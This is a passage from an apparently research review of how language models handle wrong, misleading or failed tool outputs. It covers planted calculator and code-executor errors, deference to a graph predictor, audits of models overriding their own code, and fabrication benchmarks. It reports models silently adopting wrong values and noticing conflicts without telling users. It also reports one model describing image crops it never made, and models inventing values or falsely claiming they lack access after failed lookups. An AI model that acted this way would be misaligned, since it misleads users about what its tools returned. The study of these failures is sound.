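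Sun and colleagues then added 300 correct returns and asked the models only to accept or reject each one. GPT-3.5 judged 79% of them correctly, and GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 judged 92% correctly. Guessing would give 50%. So GPT-3.5 could often recognise a wrong return that it would have used if asked for the answer. In this test, warnings led the smaller models to reject many correct returns.

Models most easily noticed errors that changed the most characters, and the numerical size of the error mattered much less. Sign inversion was easiest to notice for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, a wrong magnitude for GPT-3.5 and Command-R, and a wrong last digit for Command-R+. All five models rejected far fewer wrong results when the correct answer was above a million. They caught errors more often on equations they could solve, but the larger models also rejected most wrong results on equations they had failed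 to solve. This is possible because a model can know, for example, that a product must end in zero without knowing the product.

### Altered code output and newer models

Yang and colleagues, whose altered web searches the previous section described, also altered the output of a working code executor. The 14 models they tested, all much newer than Sun's, wrote and ran Python to evaluate 300 expressions, 50 each for addition, multiplication, division, remainders, logarithms and powers. The harness multiplied every number the code printed by a factor that was fixed for each problem, so running the code again gave the same wrong value. In the main condition, the altered value was between half and twice the size of the true one, and the harness also flipped its sign in half of the problems.

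The models gave the altered value as their answer 35.5% of the time, although they solved 85.3% of the problems without a tool. On problems that a model could solve unaided, it still gave the altered value instead of the right answer 33.5% of the time.

The models adopted the wrong value 56.3% of the time when its sign stayed the same and 14.7% of the time when the sign flipped. The overall figure is the midpoint of these two rates, so it depends on how many conspicuous errors the researchers chose to plant. Adoption was also lower for addition, which is easy to check, than for logarithms (13.0% versus 57.1%). Even when the value was between 2 and 101 times too large or too small, the models adopted it 24.5% of the time.

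GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and Muse-Glimmer-30B each solved about 93% of the problems unaided, but they adopted the altered values in 48.8%, 60.4% and 4.9% of runs respectively, so skill at arithmetic does not explain the differences between models.

Reasoning before answering cut the rate of adopting wrong values from 37.9% to 19.2% for the larger of two Qwen3 models and from 52.2% to 39.4% for the smaller, though the smaller model did not improve on the very large errors. When the models did adopt a wrong value, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 96.0% of runs for the larger model and 87.9% for the smaller, and it contained the correct value in 64.2% and 73.0%, respectively. The larger model warned the user in 12 of 173 such runs and the smaller in none of 355.

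Interpreters almost never miscalculate, so by the earlier rule (follow the return when q > p), a model whose own answer differs from the interpreter's should usually suspect its own working. This reasoning fails when the returned value is impossible, such as a negative result from raising a positive number to a power, and it does not justify hiding the disagreement from the user.

The models treated the executor as a special authority. Six models adopted a wrong number 40.2% of the time when it came from the executor, compared with 1.8% when the user supplied the same number. The prompts also differed, because the one in the executor condition instructed the model to use the tool.

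Nearly every model made more calls when the returns were altered, which suggests that the models were somewhat suspicious. But *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) points out that extra calls are not evidence of recovery, because an agent may repeat a computation or consult the same unreliable source, and in Yang's harness repeating the computation could never help.

Yang and colleagues repeated the test with 871 math word problems and seven models, without flipping any signs. The models adopted the wrong result 21.5% of the time, compared with 56.3% for bare expressions when the sign was kept. Word problems may offer more clues that a result is wrong, since scaling a count of people or eggs usually produces a fraction.

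Models recover more easily from a tool fault that lasts only one call. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) altered at most one tool result per problem, nearly always the first, and later calls worked normally. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 answered all their graded problems correctly when no result was altered. With one altered, Haiku was right on 21 of 29 (72.4%) and Sonnet on 22 of 27 (81.5%). When the harness intercepted the first answer and prompted the model to check its work, both models scored 100% again.

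Part of that recovery came from the tool. In 50 of the 55 graded runs with an altered return and a compulsory check, the model made another tool call afterwards, and every such call reached a working tool. The problems were also easy enough to solve mentally, although the prompt told the models to use tools instead of working by hand. An optional verifier helped little because the models called it in only 26 of 109 runs.

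Many tools return values that arithmetic can't check, such as a car's fuel level or the contents of a folder. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, put plausible but wrong values of this kind into multi-step tasks. Six models treated the wrong value as a problem in 58.8% of trials, but they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the value was correct. Telling two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check every result barely changed how often they detected wrong values (60.6% before, 59.6% after). Sun's warning had worked much better, perhaps because Sun's models had only one calculation to examine, while Kraishan's had to notice the error while carrying out a plan.

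Kraishan also found that reasoning models flagged faults of all kinds 9.3 percentage points less often than the non-reasoning versions of the same models. This seems to conflict with Yang's results, but Kraishan counted only what an agent wrote after the tool returned its result, and Yang's Qwen3 models often noticed a problem without mentioning it to the user.

### A graph predictor as the tool

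Sun and colleagues tested two tools that make mistakes in normal operation, an object detector and an action planner for a simulated household robot. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro had to accept or reject each tool output after seeing the robot's view. Their best F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms, were between 60 and 69 out of 100. The models often rejected outputs whose mistakes did not matter to the task.

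Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, studied a fallible predictor in more detail. Their main data set is a network of about 169,000 research papers, in which links are citations and each paper belongs to one of 40 subject classes. A *graph neural network* learns to predict a paper's class from the paper's own features and those of the papers it is linked to. Wang and Vemuri trained one, froze it, and compared four ways of classifying a paper:

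- An agent reads the paper's title and abstract and can call the graph network.
- An agent reads the same text and can look up the known classes of up to ten linked papers.
- The graph network predicts the class alone.
- An agent reads the text and has no tool.

The agent with the graph network could make three kinds of call. One returned the predicted class and a confidence, another returned an anomaly score, and the third returned the probability of a link to a given paper. According to the prompt, a higher anomaly score meant the network was more likely to be wrong. The agent could make up to six calls per paper.

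With Qwen2.5-7B as the agent, the final answer matched the network's prediction 97.6% to 99.2% of the time. In 83% of queries, the agent made exactly one call, to get the predicted class, without requesting the anomaly score. Its answers with the tool matched its answers without it only 17% to 37% of the time. The agreement with the tool is good evidence of deference, even though nobody altered the tool's output, because the model's own answers differed too much for the match to be a coincidence.

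Wang and Vemuri grouped papers by *homophily*, the share of linked papers in the same class. The table gives each arrangement's accuracy as a fraction.

| Linked papers in the same class | Agent with graph network | Graph network alone | Agent with linked papers' classes | Agent with no tool | Oracle | Oracle gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
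| 30% to 70% | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| 70% or more | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.93 | 0.22 |

The *oracle* is an imaginary chooser that sees all three agents' answers to a paper and always picks a correct one if there is one. The *oracle gap* is its accuracy minus that of the agent with the graph network:

oracle gap = P(agent with graph network wrong, another agent right)

A gap of 0.22 means that on 22% of papers, the agent with the network was wrong and at least one of the others was right. Wang and Vemuri call this the cost of deferring.

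That description is too strong for two reasons. The agent with the graph network could not look up linked papers' classes, so part of the gap comes from answers it could not have reached. An oracle also chooses with hindsight, and its gap can only be zero or positive, so even a poor alternative widens the gap whenever it happens to be right. By the q > p rule, the agent was right to prefer the network to its own unaided answer, because the network was more accurate in every group. Its failure was to treat every prediction alike and not read the anomaly score. It is unknown whether reading the score would have helped, because Wang and Vemuri did not include it in their tests of when to trust the network.

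### A gate that chooses the source

Those tests used a *routing gate*, a rule outside the agent that picks which answer to use for each paper. If enough of a paper's linked papers with known classes shared one class, the gate used the answer from the agent that looked up those classes. Otherwise, it used the answer from the agent with the graph network. Xu and colleagues have a related confidence-based gate for mathematics.

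The gate raised accuracy from 0.71 to 0.83 in the high-homophily group, but reduced it from 0.44 to 0.41 in the middle group and from 0.29 to 0.18 in the low group. Overall accuracy was 0.475, against 0.481 for simply following the network. The gate fails when linked papers agree with one another but not with the paper in question, as when a paper on databases cites mostly papers on machine learning. A first run showed an overall gain of 0.07, which disappeared over five runs.

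A router trained on four features, including the network's confidence and the number of links, reached 0.496. Wang and Vemuri estimated the best that any gate could do with those features at 0.508 by one method and 0.537 by another, against 0.656 for the oracle. Most of the oracle's advantage therefore seems to depend on information that these features don't contain, so a more sceptical agent with the same information could not have closed much of the gap.

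On a second network, made up of Wikipedia articles on computer science, the agent again agreed with the predictor 96% to 100% of the time. The gap on this network was largest in the low-homophily group, at 0.23, and was 0.03 in the high-homophily group.

### Whether stronger models defer more

Wang and Vemuri ran the same experiment with smaller Qwen2.5 models. The 0.5-billion-parameter model could barely call the tool. Average agreement with the graph network was 0.60 at 1.5 billion parameters, 0.97 at 3 billion and 0.98 at 7 billion. Wang and Vemuri conclude that more capable models defer more to the tool.

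Nearly all of the rise came between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and it may mostly reflect competence, because better models relay a tool's result more reliably, whether or not the result is correct. When the 1.5-billion model departed from the network's prediction, it usually did worse, with accuracy 0.12 to 0.28 below the network's. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) shows a similar rise with a solver that is always right. With the solver, Qwen-2.5-7B answered 76% of problems correctly and OpenAI's o3-mini 94%, and the failures came from formatting, parsing and copying the solver's answer.

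Models can fail to use even a correct return. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, replaced a calculator's returns with the final answer to each word problem. Accuracy was 89.2% for Qwen3-4B, 93.4% for Qwen3-32B and 82.2% for GPT-4.1 mini, which had scored 90.7% without a tool. Some of these errors may be reasonable, since a calculator that returns the final answer when called for an intermediate sum appears to be broken.

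The oracle gap also grew with model size. In the high-homophily group, it rose from 0.12 at 3 billion parameters to 0.22 at 7 billion. Agreement with the network hardly changed between those sizes, so the gap grew because the other agents' answers improved.

When researchers make a tool return wrong results, larger models usually follow them less. Sun's results fit this pattern, with GPT-4 doing far better than GPT-3.5 and Command-R+ far better than Command-R. Yang's results allow five comparisons between a smaller and a larger model from the same family. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model adopted the wrong value, with the smaller model first.

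| Models | Web search | Code executor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B, 235B | 81.9, 75.7 | 52.2, 37.9 |
| Gemma 4 12B, 31B | 78.9, 66.0 | 21.0, 20.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, mini | 83.4, 72.0 | 60.4, 48.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, 120B | 81.4, 77.2 | 54.6, 58.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 3.7 Flash | 44.0, 41.1 | 23.8, 8.3 |

The larger model did better in nine of the ten comparisons, though often only slightly, and the larger Gemini model is also newer. The one larger model in Varlamov and colleagues' memory tests had mixed results.

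Comparing q and p explains much of this. As models grow, their own arithmetic and factual answers improve, so it makes more sense for them to reject a wrong tool result. In the paper-classification task, a 7-billion-parameter model working alone was much less accurate than the graph network, so it made little sense for the model to depart from the network's predictions. Doing so would make more sense for a stronger model if its unaided accuracy came close to the network's, but Wang and Vemuri tested nothing larger than 7 billion parameters.

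Capability may also make no difference when a tool's output includes an explicit conclusion. In *Derivation Depth Exposes Reasoning Failures in Tool-Augmented Music Analysis* (2026), models answered multiple-choice questions about music with the help of an analysis tool. When the researchers reversed the conclusion in the tool's report, every model scored 0%, including the frontier models and even when the audio was available. When the report gave measurements and left one step of inference to the model, accuracy fell by up to 43 points, so the models differed in how well they could use evidence that did not contain the answer.

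A model's family can matter more than its size. With an English version of the prompt, which was originally in Chinese, Mistral-7B agreed with the graph network 53% of the time and OLMo-2-7B 60%, while Qwen2.5-7B stayed at 98%. Disagreeing with the network made Mistral and OLMo less accurate. They classified 32% and 36% of the papers correctly, compared with 49% for the network.

Wang and Vemuri's evidence that larger models defer more to the predictor comes from one family of small models, with 50 papers in each group per run. Their prompt also told the agent to call tools before answering, so the experiment can't show whether a stronger model would choose to consult the predictor less often. None of these experiments isolates the effect of capability, which would require comparing models of different sizes on questions they answer equally accurately without tools, using a tool with a known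 error rate.

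## Audits of how models treat the output of code they wrote

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the values that the tools returned. An *audit* instead examines unaltered runs, in which the model writes its own reasoning and code and an interpreter executes the code. Researchers then read the record to see whether the final answer followed the reasoning or the code's output. When the reasoning and the output disagree, the interpreter is almost never at fault, so the model has almost always made a mistake in its reasoning, its code, or both.

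### Wrong answers in mathematics

Xu and colleagues audited more than 32,000 cases from open models that use tool-integrated reasoning on mathematics problems. They had another language model label each case, using the reference answer and a worked solution. Two labels covered cases where the model's reasoning contradicted the code's output, one for when the model went with its reasoning and one for when it went with the output. The third label was for cases that fit neither description.

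Between 40% and 60% of the wrong answers involved a contradiction between the model's reasoning and the output of its code. The model went with its reasoning in more than half of those cases, so it overrode the code's output in more than a fifth of all wrong answers.

In a separate prompt, Xu and colleagues asked the judge whether the code had returned the correct result. If it had, but the model's final answer was wrong, they labeled the case "Tool Ignored". They tested four models on four sets of hard problems, and these cases made up at least 15% of the errors for every model on every set.

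Their example is the earlier problem about the smallest squared distance from the origin to the curve y = ½x² − 9, where the code returned 17 and the model answered 18. The model's answer is the squared distance to the points where the curve crosses the horizontal axis. Checking the point (4, −1), which is on the curve, would have shown that 18 is not the minimum, because that point's squared distance from the origin is 4² + 1² = 17.

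The "Tool Ignored" label covers more than this kind of case. The judge is instructed to consider only whether the return was correct, so a model that accepted the return and then copied it wrongly would get the same label as one that rejected it. The scheme also has no clear label for a run with two programs, one right and one wrong, in which a model that followed the wrong program would still be deferring to a return. Xu and colleagues do not report comparing the judge's labels with a human reader's.

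The 15% is also a share of errors. ReTool-32B, one of the models in the paper, correctly answers 84.6% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test. If it ignored the code's output in 15% of its errors, that would be 2.3% of all the problems. SimpleTIR-32B gets half of the problems right in a harder set from a US school competition, so the same share of its errors would be 7.5% of the problems.

Models of this kind also make the opposite mistake of accepting a program's result too readily. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025), which introduced another of the models that Xu and colleagues used, examined that model's answers to 60 competition problems. Code that ran without errors often produced a result that looked valid, which could lead the model to stop reasoning too early and answer wrongly. Crashes did not always prevent a correct answer, as 39.4% of the correct responses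 included at least one program that failed to run. In some of these, the model reached the right answer after revising the code.

### What the wrong answers leave out

Suppose a model's reasoning and its code disagree on 100 problems where the code is right, and the model follows the code on 70 and overrides it on 30. It then answers 70 correctly and 30 incorrectly. An audit of wrong answers would include only the 30 cases where the model overrode correct output, so it would not show that the model usually followed the code.

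A fuller version of this invented example adds 20 problems where only the reasoning is right and 20 where both are wrong. The model again overrides the code on 30% of the problems in each group.

| Conflict | Problems | Model follows the return | Model overrides the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the return is right | 100 | 70 right answers | 30 wrong answers |
| Only the reasoning is right | 20 | 14 wrong answers | 6 right answers |
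| Both are wrong | 20 | 14 wrong answers | 6 wrong answers |

The model overrides its code's output in 42 of the 140 conflicts between that output and its own reasoning (30%). It does so in 36 of the 64 conflicts that end in a wrong answer (56%) and 6 of the 76 that end in a right answer (8%). An audit of wrong answers alone can therefore show a model overriding its code in over half of conflicts even if the model usually follows the code.

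The size of the distortion depends on who tends to be right. Let a be the number of conflicts in which only the return is right, b the number in which only the reasoning is right, c the number in which both are wrong, and v the rate at which the model overrides, taken to be the same in all three groups. The share of overrides among wrong answers is then

v(a + c) ÷ [v(a + c) + (1 − v)(b + c)]

This is larger than v exactly when a is larger than b. So audits of errors overstate how often models override their code whenever the code alone is correct more often than the reasoning alone is, which is when an interpreter is worth having.

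Estimating the true rate requires counting conflicts in both right and wrong answers. Xu and colleagues measured conflicts among correct answers too, but in their discussion they give rates only for wrong ones. Their other results suggest that some overrides are justified. When they set a confidence gate so low that models accepted every return, accuracy was well below that of a more selective setting.

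### Crops the answer did not need

Audits of image tools have examined whether the tools contributed to models' correct answers. In *CodeV* (2025), Hou, Xu and colleagues studied models that answer questions about small details in large photographs and can crop the picture for a closer look. They gave GPT-4o the question and each crop, without the tested model's reasoning, and asked whether the crop clearly showed any object the question mentioned. They counted a run's tool use as faithful if at least one crop did.

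On a visual search test called V\*, only 57% of the correct answers from DeepEyes and 43% of those from Pixel-Reasoner came with a relevant crop. For the rest, the model had cropped the wrong part of the image or had not cropped it at all. Hou and colleagues think that models can often guess the answer from cues such as the wording of the answer options.

Thyme, a model that writes code to edit images, produced a relevant crop in very few of its correct runs. Hou and colleagues read its responses and found that fewer than 10% called a tool. Thyme often reasoned in text as if it had a cropped image when it had not run the crop. If it then described what the crop showed, that was fabrication as the term is used here.

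The gap widened as the images got larger. At 8K resolution, the largest size, DeepEyes answered 69.1% of questions correctly, but only 6.7% of questions had both a correct answer and a relevant crop. GPT-4o may have missed some small objects in these crops, which would make the 6.7% figure too low.

A model may not have used a crop even if the crop is relevant, since it may have already settled on its answer. Hou and colleagues therefore ran a perturbation test. They replaced every returned image with a masked image, random noise, a crop from elsewhere in the picture, or nothing, and recorded whether the model's reasoning, its later tool calls, or its answer changed. The last three columns of the table give the results for the crop from elsewhere. Hou and colleagues trained one of the models, CodeV, themselves, with a reward for relevant crops.

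| Model | Correct on V\* (%) | Correct with a relevant crop (%) | Reasoning changed (%) | Later tool calls changed (%) | Answer changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 84.8 | 49.7 | 5.2 | 0.5 | 5.2 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 79.6 | 34.1 | 28.3 | 6.3 | 1.0 |
| Thyme | 82.7 | 7.0 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| CodeV | 84.8 | 68.0 | 82.7 | 44.5 | 8.9 |

The wrong crop changed CodeV's reasoning in most runs and DeepEyes's in hardly any, but the answers rarely changed for any of the models. Hou and colleagues report that when the images were useless, CodeV often switched to reasoning in text or answered directly, and so reached the same answer without them. The test has no control in which the model receives the same image a second time, so chance may explain some of the changes of a few per cent.

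Wang and colleagues also measured accuracy in the random-crop test mentioned earlier. With every crop replaced, DeepEyes went from 83.3% to 83.8% on V\*, Thyme from 83.2% to 82.2%, and Pixel Reasoner from 84.8% to 82.7%, but Mini-o3 fell from 87.8% to 23.6% and Qwen3-VL-8B from 91.1% to 30.4%. Part of that drop came from runs that hit the limit on tool calls without giving an answer, which happened in 84.8% of Mini-o3's runs and 59.2% of Qwen3-VL-8B's. Making the models answer at that point recovered some of the loss, but accuracy stayed well below normal.

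They also sorted ordinary runs by whether any returned crop had affected the model's preference between the answer options. In 72.8% of DeepEyes's runs and 70.7% of Qwen3-VL-8B's, either no crop affected it or the model was already nearly certain before the first call. In the written reasoning from these runs, the model had already committed to its final answer before the call about 58% of the time, compared with about 28% in runs where the tool was useful.

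Qwen3-VL-8B thus appears unaffected by its tool outputs in one test and highly sensitive to them in another. Both results can be true because a crop that confirms the answer the model would already give adds almost nothing, whereas a crop that plainly doesn't match the request can trigger a long series of further calls. How much normal outputs contribute therefore does not predict how a model will respond to a strange one.

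The two image audits show that many correct answers do not depend on the tool call that precedes them. They do not measure overriding in the strict sense, because a random crop contains no competing answer, so it is sensible for a model to ignore the crop and answer correctly.

### Better answers and thinner proofs

Models can also rely too much on code output when all of it is correct. In *From Proof to Program* (2025), Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka compared seven models with and without a code interpreter on 1,000 competition problems, chosen so that Python would help but could not supply a full solution. They were looking for a failure they call *Tool-Induced Myopia*, in which access to a tool narrows a model's reasoning to what the tool can compute.

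One of their problems asks for the minimum of

a/(b³ + 4) + b/(c³ + 4) + c/(d³ + 4) + d/(a³ + 4)

where a, b, c and d are non-negative and add up to 4. Without the interpreter, the model looked for a minimum among points where all four variables are positive, then examined the cases where at least one is zero, and arrived at 2/3. With the interpreter, it tried several patterns numerically, drew random samples, found nothing below 2/3, and declared 2/3 the global minimum. Both answers are correct. The code's returns were correct too, but a search over samples can't show that no smaller value exists.

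Average accuracy rose from 37.6% without the interpreter to 43.3% with it. Nearly all of that rise came from o4-mini (up 19.3 points, from 45.1% to 64.4%), Claude Opus 4 (up 12.5 points) and GPT-5 (up 4.4 points). GPT-4.1-mini did slightly worse with the interpreter.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues assessed the written solutions with three measures, using only problems the models had answered correctly. GPT-5 compared the solution written with the tool to the one written without it and picked the one with better reasoning. It also counted how many steps of a reference solution were missing. A smaller model trained to spot faulty steps scored each step of the written solutions.

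| Average over seven models | Without interpreter | With interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct (%) | 37.6 | 43.3 |
| Judged the better solution (%) | 52.4 | 47.6 |
| Reference steps missing (%) | 45.9 | 48.8 |
| Step-checking score (%) | 76.7 | 71.1 |

All three measures moved in the same direction, by 3 to 6 points, but the results varied by model. GPT-5, acting as judge, preferred Claude Opus 4's tool-assisted solutions (58.6%) and, narrowly, o4-mini's (50.9%). These two models gained the most accuracy from the tool. The step-checking model is an unreliable measure, since it rated GPT-4.1's solutions far above those of the much stronger GPT-5. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge that such models struggle with long solutions.

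GPT-4.1-mini had the largest loss in the head-to-head comparison, where its solutions without the tool won 58.6% of the time. But it called the interpreter on only 16.4% of the problems, so most of its runs had no output to use. Something else must explain much of the loss, perhaps the different instructions or settings that come with the tool.

For most models, solutions with more tool calls omitted more reference steps, contained more faulty steps, and lost more often to the version written without the tool. But harder problems leave more room for gaps, and they probably also prompt more calls. The length and complexity of the code made no clear difference.

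GPT-5 also classified the errors in solutions whose final answers were right. With the interpreter, logic errors became more common in all seven models, and unsupported assumptions did in six. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues conclude that errors shift away from arithmetic, but arithmetic and algebra errors fell in only four of the seven models.

Finally, they read 70 solutions themselves, ten from each model, and found the failure in 54.3%. This figure doesn't estimate how common the failure is, because they chose solutions that GPT-5 had judged worse than the tool-free version, that the step-checking model had flagged, and that had the most missing steps.

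Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found models deferring to returned results in the same subject where Xu and colleagues found models overriding them. Their study also suggests that deference has a drawback that accuracy scores don't measure. A model can reject a wrong result only if it has some other basis for an answer, and a model that replaces its derivation with a numerical search no longer has one. If the search contained a bug, neither the model nor a reader would have much chance of noticing it from the written solution. The study did not plant wrong results, so this remains a prediction.

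### How well language models judge the records

Most of these audits depend on a language model to read the runs. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), by Qiu, Liu and colleagues, tested how well language models do this. They took real records of agents using tools and had models alter one turn in each, adjusting the later turns to fit. The altered records make up the HaluAgent part of their benchmark. In some, the agent makes a bad plan or a bad call. In others, it makes the right call but misreports what the tool returned, such as giving an author's ID as 8 when the database returned 5.

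Fourteen models then judged whether each record contained such an error. On a set where half the records were altered, guessing would score 50%. GPT-5.4 had the best accuracy in English, at 72.36%. In Chinese, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 64.55%, and nearly all the other models were close to 50%.

On average, the judges flagged 83.9% of the records with a misreported return, but when they flagged a record, they identified the turn where the error began only 51.6% of the time. Their overall accuracy averaged 72.36%, which implies that they also flagged about 39% of the sound records.

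False alarms on that scale could distort an audit badly. Let r be the true share of runs with a conflict, s the chance that the judge flags a run with one, and f the chance that it flags a run without one. The audit will report

s·r + f·(1 − r)

With s = 0.839 and f = 0.39, a true rate of 10% would appear as about 44%, which is within the range Xu and colleagues report.

Their judge probably did much better than this, because it had the reference answer and a worked solution and only had to compare values in a mathematics problem. The HaluAgent judges had to follow a long exchange about flights, films or databases with no answer key. Some of HaluAgent's labels are also doubtful. Annotators who checked a sample judged 92.19% of the English alterations valid and 84.10% of the Chinese ones. A model's accuracy on the altered records was only weakly correlated (0.17) with its accuracy on errors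 that agents had made by themselves.

The judge in *CodeV* had an even easier task, since it only had to decide whether a picture showed an object. Judging errors are most likely to affect results that depend on how a judge interprets an argument, such as whether a model's reasoning contradicted its code or which of two correct solutions was better reasoned.

### Why audits and planted conflicts disagree

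When researchers plant wrong values in lookup results, models usually adopt them, even in most cases where Varlamov and colleagues had seen the models answer correctly from memory. In the mathematics audit, models kept their own answers in over half of the conflicts examined. The results differ partly because the tools differ. In the planted experiments, models adopted wrong values from an altered code executor about half as often as plausible wrong answers from web search. Models that can work out an answer also defer to tools less than models that can only remember one, whichever method researchers use.

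**Selection on errors.** In the invented example above, the override rate is 30% over all conflicts but 56% in an audit of wrong answers. Auditing only wrong answers must inflate the rate to some extent whenever the code is the only correct source more often than the reasoning is. Nobody has measured by how much, which would require the override rate over all conflicts, including those where the final answer was right. The planted experiments avoid the problem because researchers count every conflict they create.

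A database lookup brings in information from outside the model, but a program the model wrote can repeat the model's own misunderstanding of the problem. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) makes this point about school mathematics problems with altered wording and numbers. If the model sets up the wrong equation, the interpreter solves it exactly and returns a wrong answer with no sign of an error, whereas a model reasoning in words may still recover. A tool's result is the better choice when it is more reliable than the model's own answer (q > p). Self-written code lowers q, so it can be reasonable for the model to override its results more often.

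Models also seem to have some information about when their code is doubtful. Xu and colleagues found that models assigned lower probabilities to the words of their code when a separate model gave the reasoning before it a lower score. But testing this explanation requires giving a model the same result twice, once from its own program and once from a program it didn't write, and no study discussed here does that.

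The prompt for SimpleTIR, one of the models that Xu and colleagues used, describes the result of running code as auxiliary and adds that "you can choose to believe or not believe it". A prompt in ToolFailBench instead calls the tool's output "ground truth". A model that follows its instructions could therefore override the output in one study and defer to it in the other. Xu and colleagues did not vary the sentence in the SimpleTIR prompt, so its effect on their results is unknown.

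A planted lookup usually states the answer, while a program often prints an intermediate quantity from which the model must derive it. *Derivation Depth Exposes Reasoning Failures in Tool-Augmented Music Analysis* found that open models were almost always right when the tool stated the conclusion, but only about 35% of the time when it gave measurements. Some apparent overrides in mathematics may therefore be cases where the model accepted the program's output but drew the wrong inference from it.

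In most tests with planted lookup results, the model sees a question and a result. In tool-integrated reasoning, it may have written a page of reasoning towards an answer before the result arrives. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, found that seven models consistently favoured the earlier of two conflicting pieces of evidence in their input. The same bias would favour a model's reasoning over a tool result that comes after it, though the study tested conflicts between passages and did not involve tools.

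*When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) comes closer to the situation, though it tested text passages rather than code output. Models first wrote reasoning from one version of a passage, then had to answer from a version that supported a different answer. How far they followed the new version depended heavily on whether they continued their own earlier reasoning or received it as text in a separate call. Having models reason again from scratch corrected most of the conflicts, but telling them to verify the old reasoning did not.

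The image audit used a real tool. When Qwen3-VL-8B was still undecided, a real crop raised its preference for the correct option by an average of 0.55 more than an irrelevant crop did, on a scale from −1 to 1. When the model was already nearly certain, the two crops had about the same effect. But a nearly certain model can't become much more certain, so this doesn't show how it would treat tool output that contradicted it.

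A direct test of whether earlier work protects a model against a wrong tool output would plant one late in a long derivation and compare its effect with that of the same output at the start. Existing experiments hardly do this. In the study by Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, the altered output came from the first tool call in 213 of 221 trials. In the other eight, the model never mentioned the fault and still answered correctly. This would be consistent with earlier work protecting the model, but all eight trials came from two problems.

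## Answers given when the tool returned nothing usable or never ran

The evidence so far covers cases where a tool returned a value the model could follow or override. Sometimes a tool instead returns an error, an empty record or unreadable text, or the model answers before any tool has run. The model should then tell the user that it has no result, or at least make clear that its answer comes from memory.

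After a failed lookup, the model's answer depends mainly on whether the tool returned an error message. When no tool has run, it is often because the harness accepted an answer that the model wrote too early.

### Lookups with no other source

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* tests what models do after a failed lookup. Its 1,024 questions cover 16 fictional company systems, including banking, flights and inventory. Each question asks for one exact value, such as the balance of account ACCT-88213-K, which no model could have memorized because the account does not exist. The harness forces a tool call on the first turn, allows more calls on the next two, and then forbids them. Every call returns the same unusable result, so retrying can't help.

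Suppose the return for the bank question has the status "ok" but gives the balance as "#Zx!!". The researchers sort the possible responses into four classes:

| Label | Response to the garbled balance |
|---|---|
| Honest report | Says that the account service sent back an unreadable value and gives no balance |
| Unfaithful refusal | Says that it is not able to access account balances, which is false, because the tool exists to do that |
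| Hedged | Gives "#Zx!!" as the apparent balance and warns that it may be corrupted |
| Fabrication | Gives an invented balance of $4,182.30, or gives "#Zx!!" as the balance with no warning |

The *dishonest rate* adds the two kinds of response that mislead the user:

dishonest rate = (fabrications + unfaithful refusals) ÷ failed lookups

Hedging hardly ever happened. The researchers found one hedged response in 5,111.

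Their fabrication label covers more than the term does in earlier sections. No tool output supports a balance of $4,182.30, so that answer is a fabrication in both senses. Repeating "#Zx!!" is closer to deference, because a different garbled string would have produced a different answer. The main rates count both kinds of answer together.

The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and used the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. On 336 questions, the tool's description did not cover the requested value, so a model could truthfully refuse for that reason. A human annotator checked ten refusals that had been labeled unfaithful on such questions and rejected all ten labels. The main analysis therefore uses the other 688 questions.

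With a deployment-style system prompt, which tells the model to base its answer on the value the tool returns, 14.10% of responses were dishonest. The table gives this rate, in percent, for each kind of failure. The neutral prompt has no instruction about tool returns, and the stricter prompt has a stronger instruction than the deployment-style prompt.

| What the tool sent back | Neutral prompt | Deployment prompt | Stricter prompt |
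|---|---|---|---|
| "ok", with "[REDACTED]" as the value | 30.2 | 45.3 | 46.5 |
| "ok", with a garbled value | 16.3 | 23.3 | 20.9 |
| "ok", with outdated information | 7.0 | 18.6 | 10.5 |
| "ok", without the needed field | 11.6 | 14.0 | 9.3 |
| "ok", with no data | 5.8 | 8.1 | 4.7 |
| "ok", with text that stops before the value | 8.1 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| "error", server fault | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "error", timeout | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
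| All eight | 10.17 | 14.10 | 12.06 |

When the tool returned the status "error", the model reported the failure on all 172 questions under the deployment prompt. When the status was "ok", the model had to work out for itself that the lookup had failed, and it often didn't.

The overall fabrication rate is an average over eight equally common kinds of failure, so it depends on the mix the researchers chose. Under the deployment prompt, the six kinds that return the status "ok" average 18.8%. A service that always reported its errors would produce a rate near zero, and one that silently redacted values a rate near 45%. The redaction figure may overstate the harm, because an answer such as "The balance is [REDACTED]" counts as a fabrication, although few users would mistake it for a balance. An outdated balance given as the current one is more likely to mislead.

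Many developers build on frameworks that come with their own system prompts. The researchers read the prompts of nine frameworks and found that none includes instructions for when a tool fails. They then tested three of the prompts unchanged. The dishonest rate was 24.67% with CrewAI's prompt, 13.41% with LlamaIndex's and 12.06% with smolagents'. Only the smolagents rate is directly comparable with 14.10%, because in the other two tests the model answered a replayed transcript in a single turn and the researchers counted all the questions. CrewAI's rate may be higher because its prompt has the firmest instruction to give a final answer.

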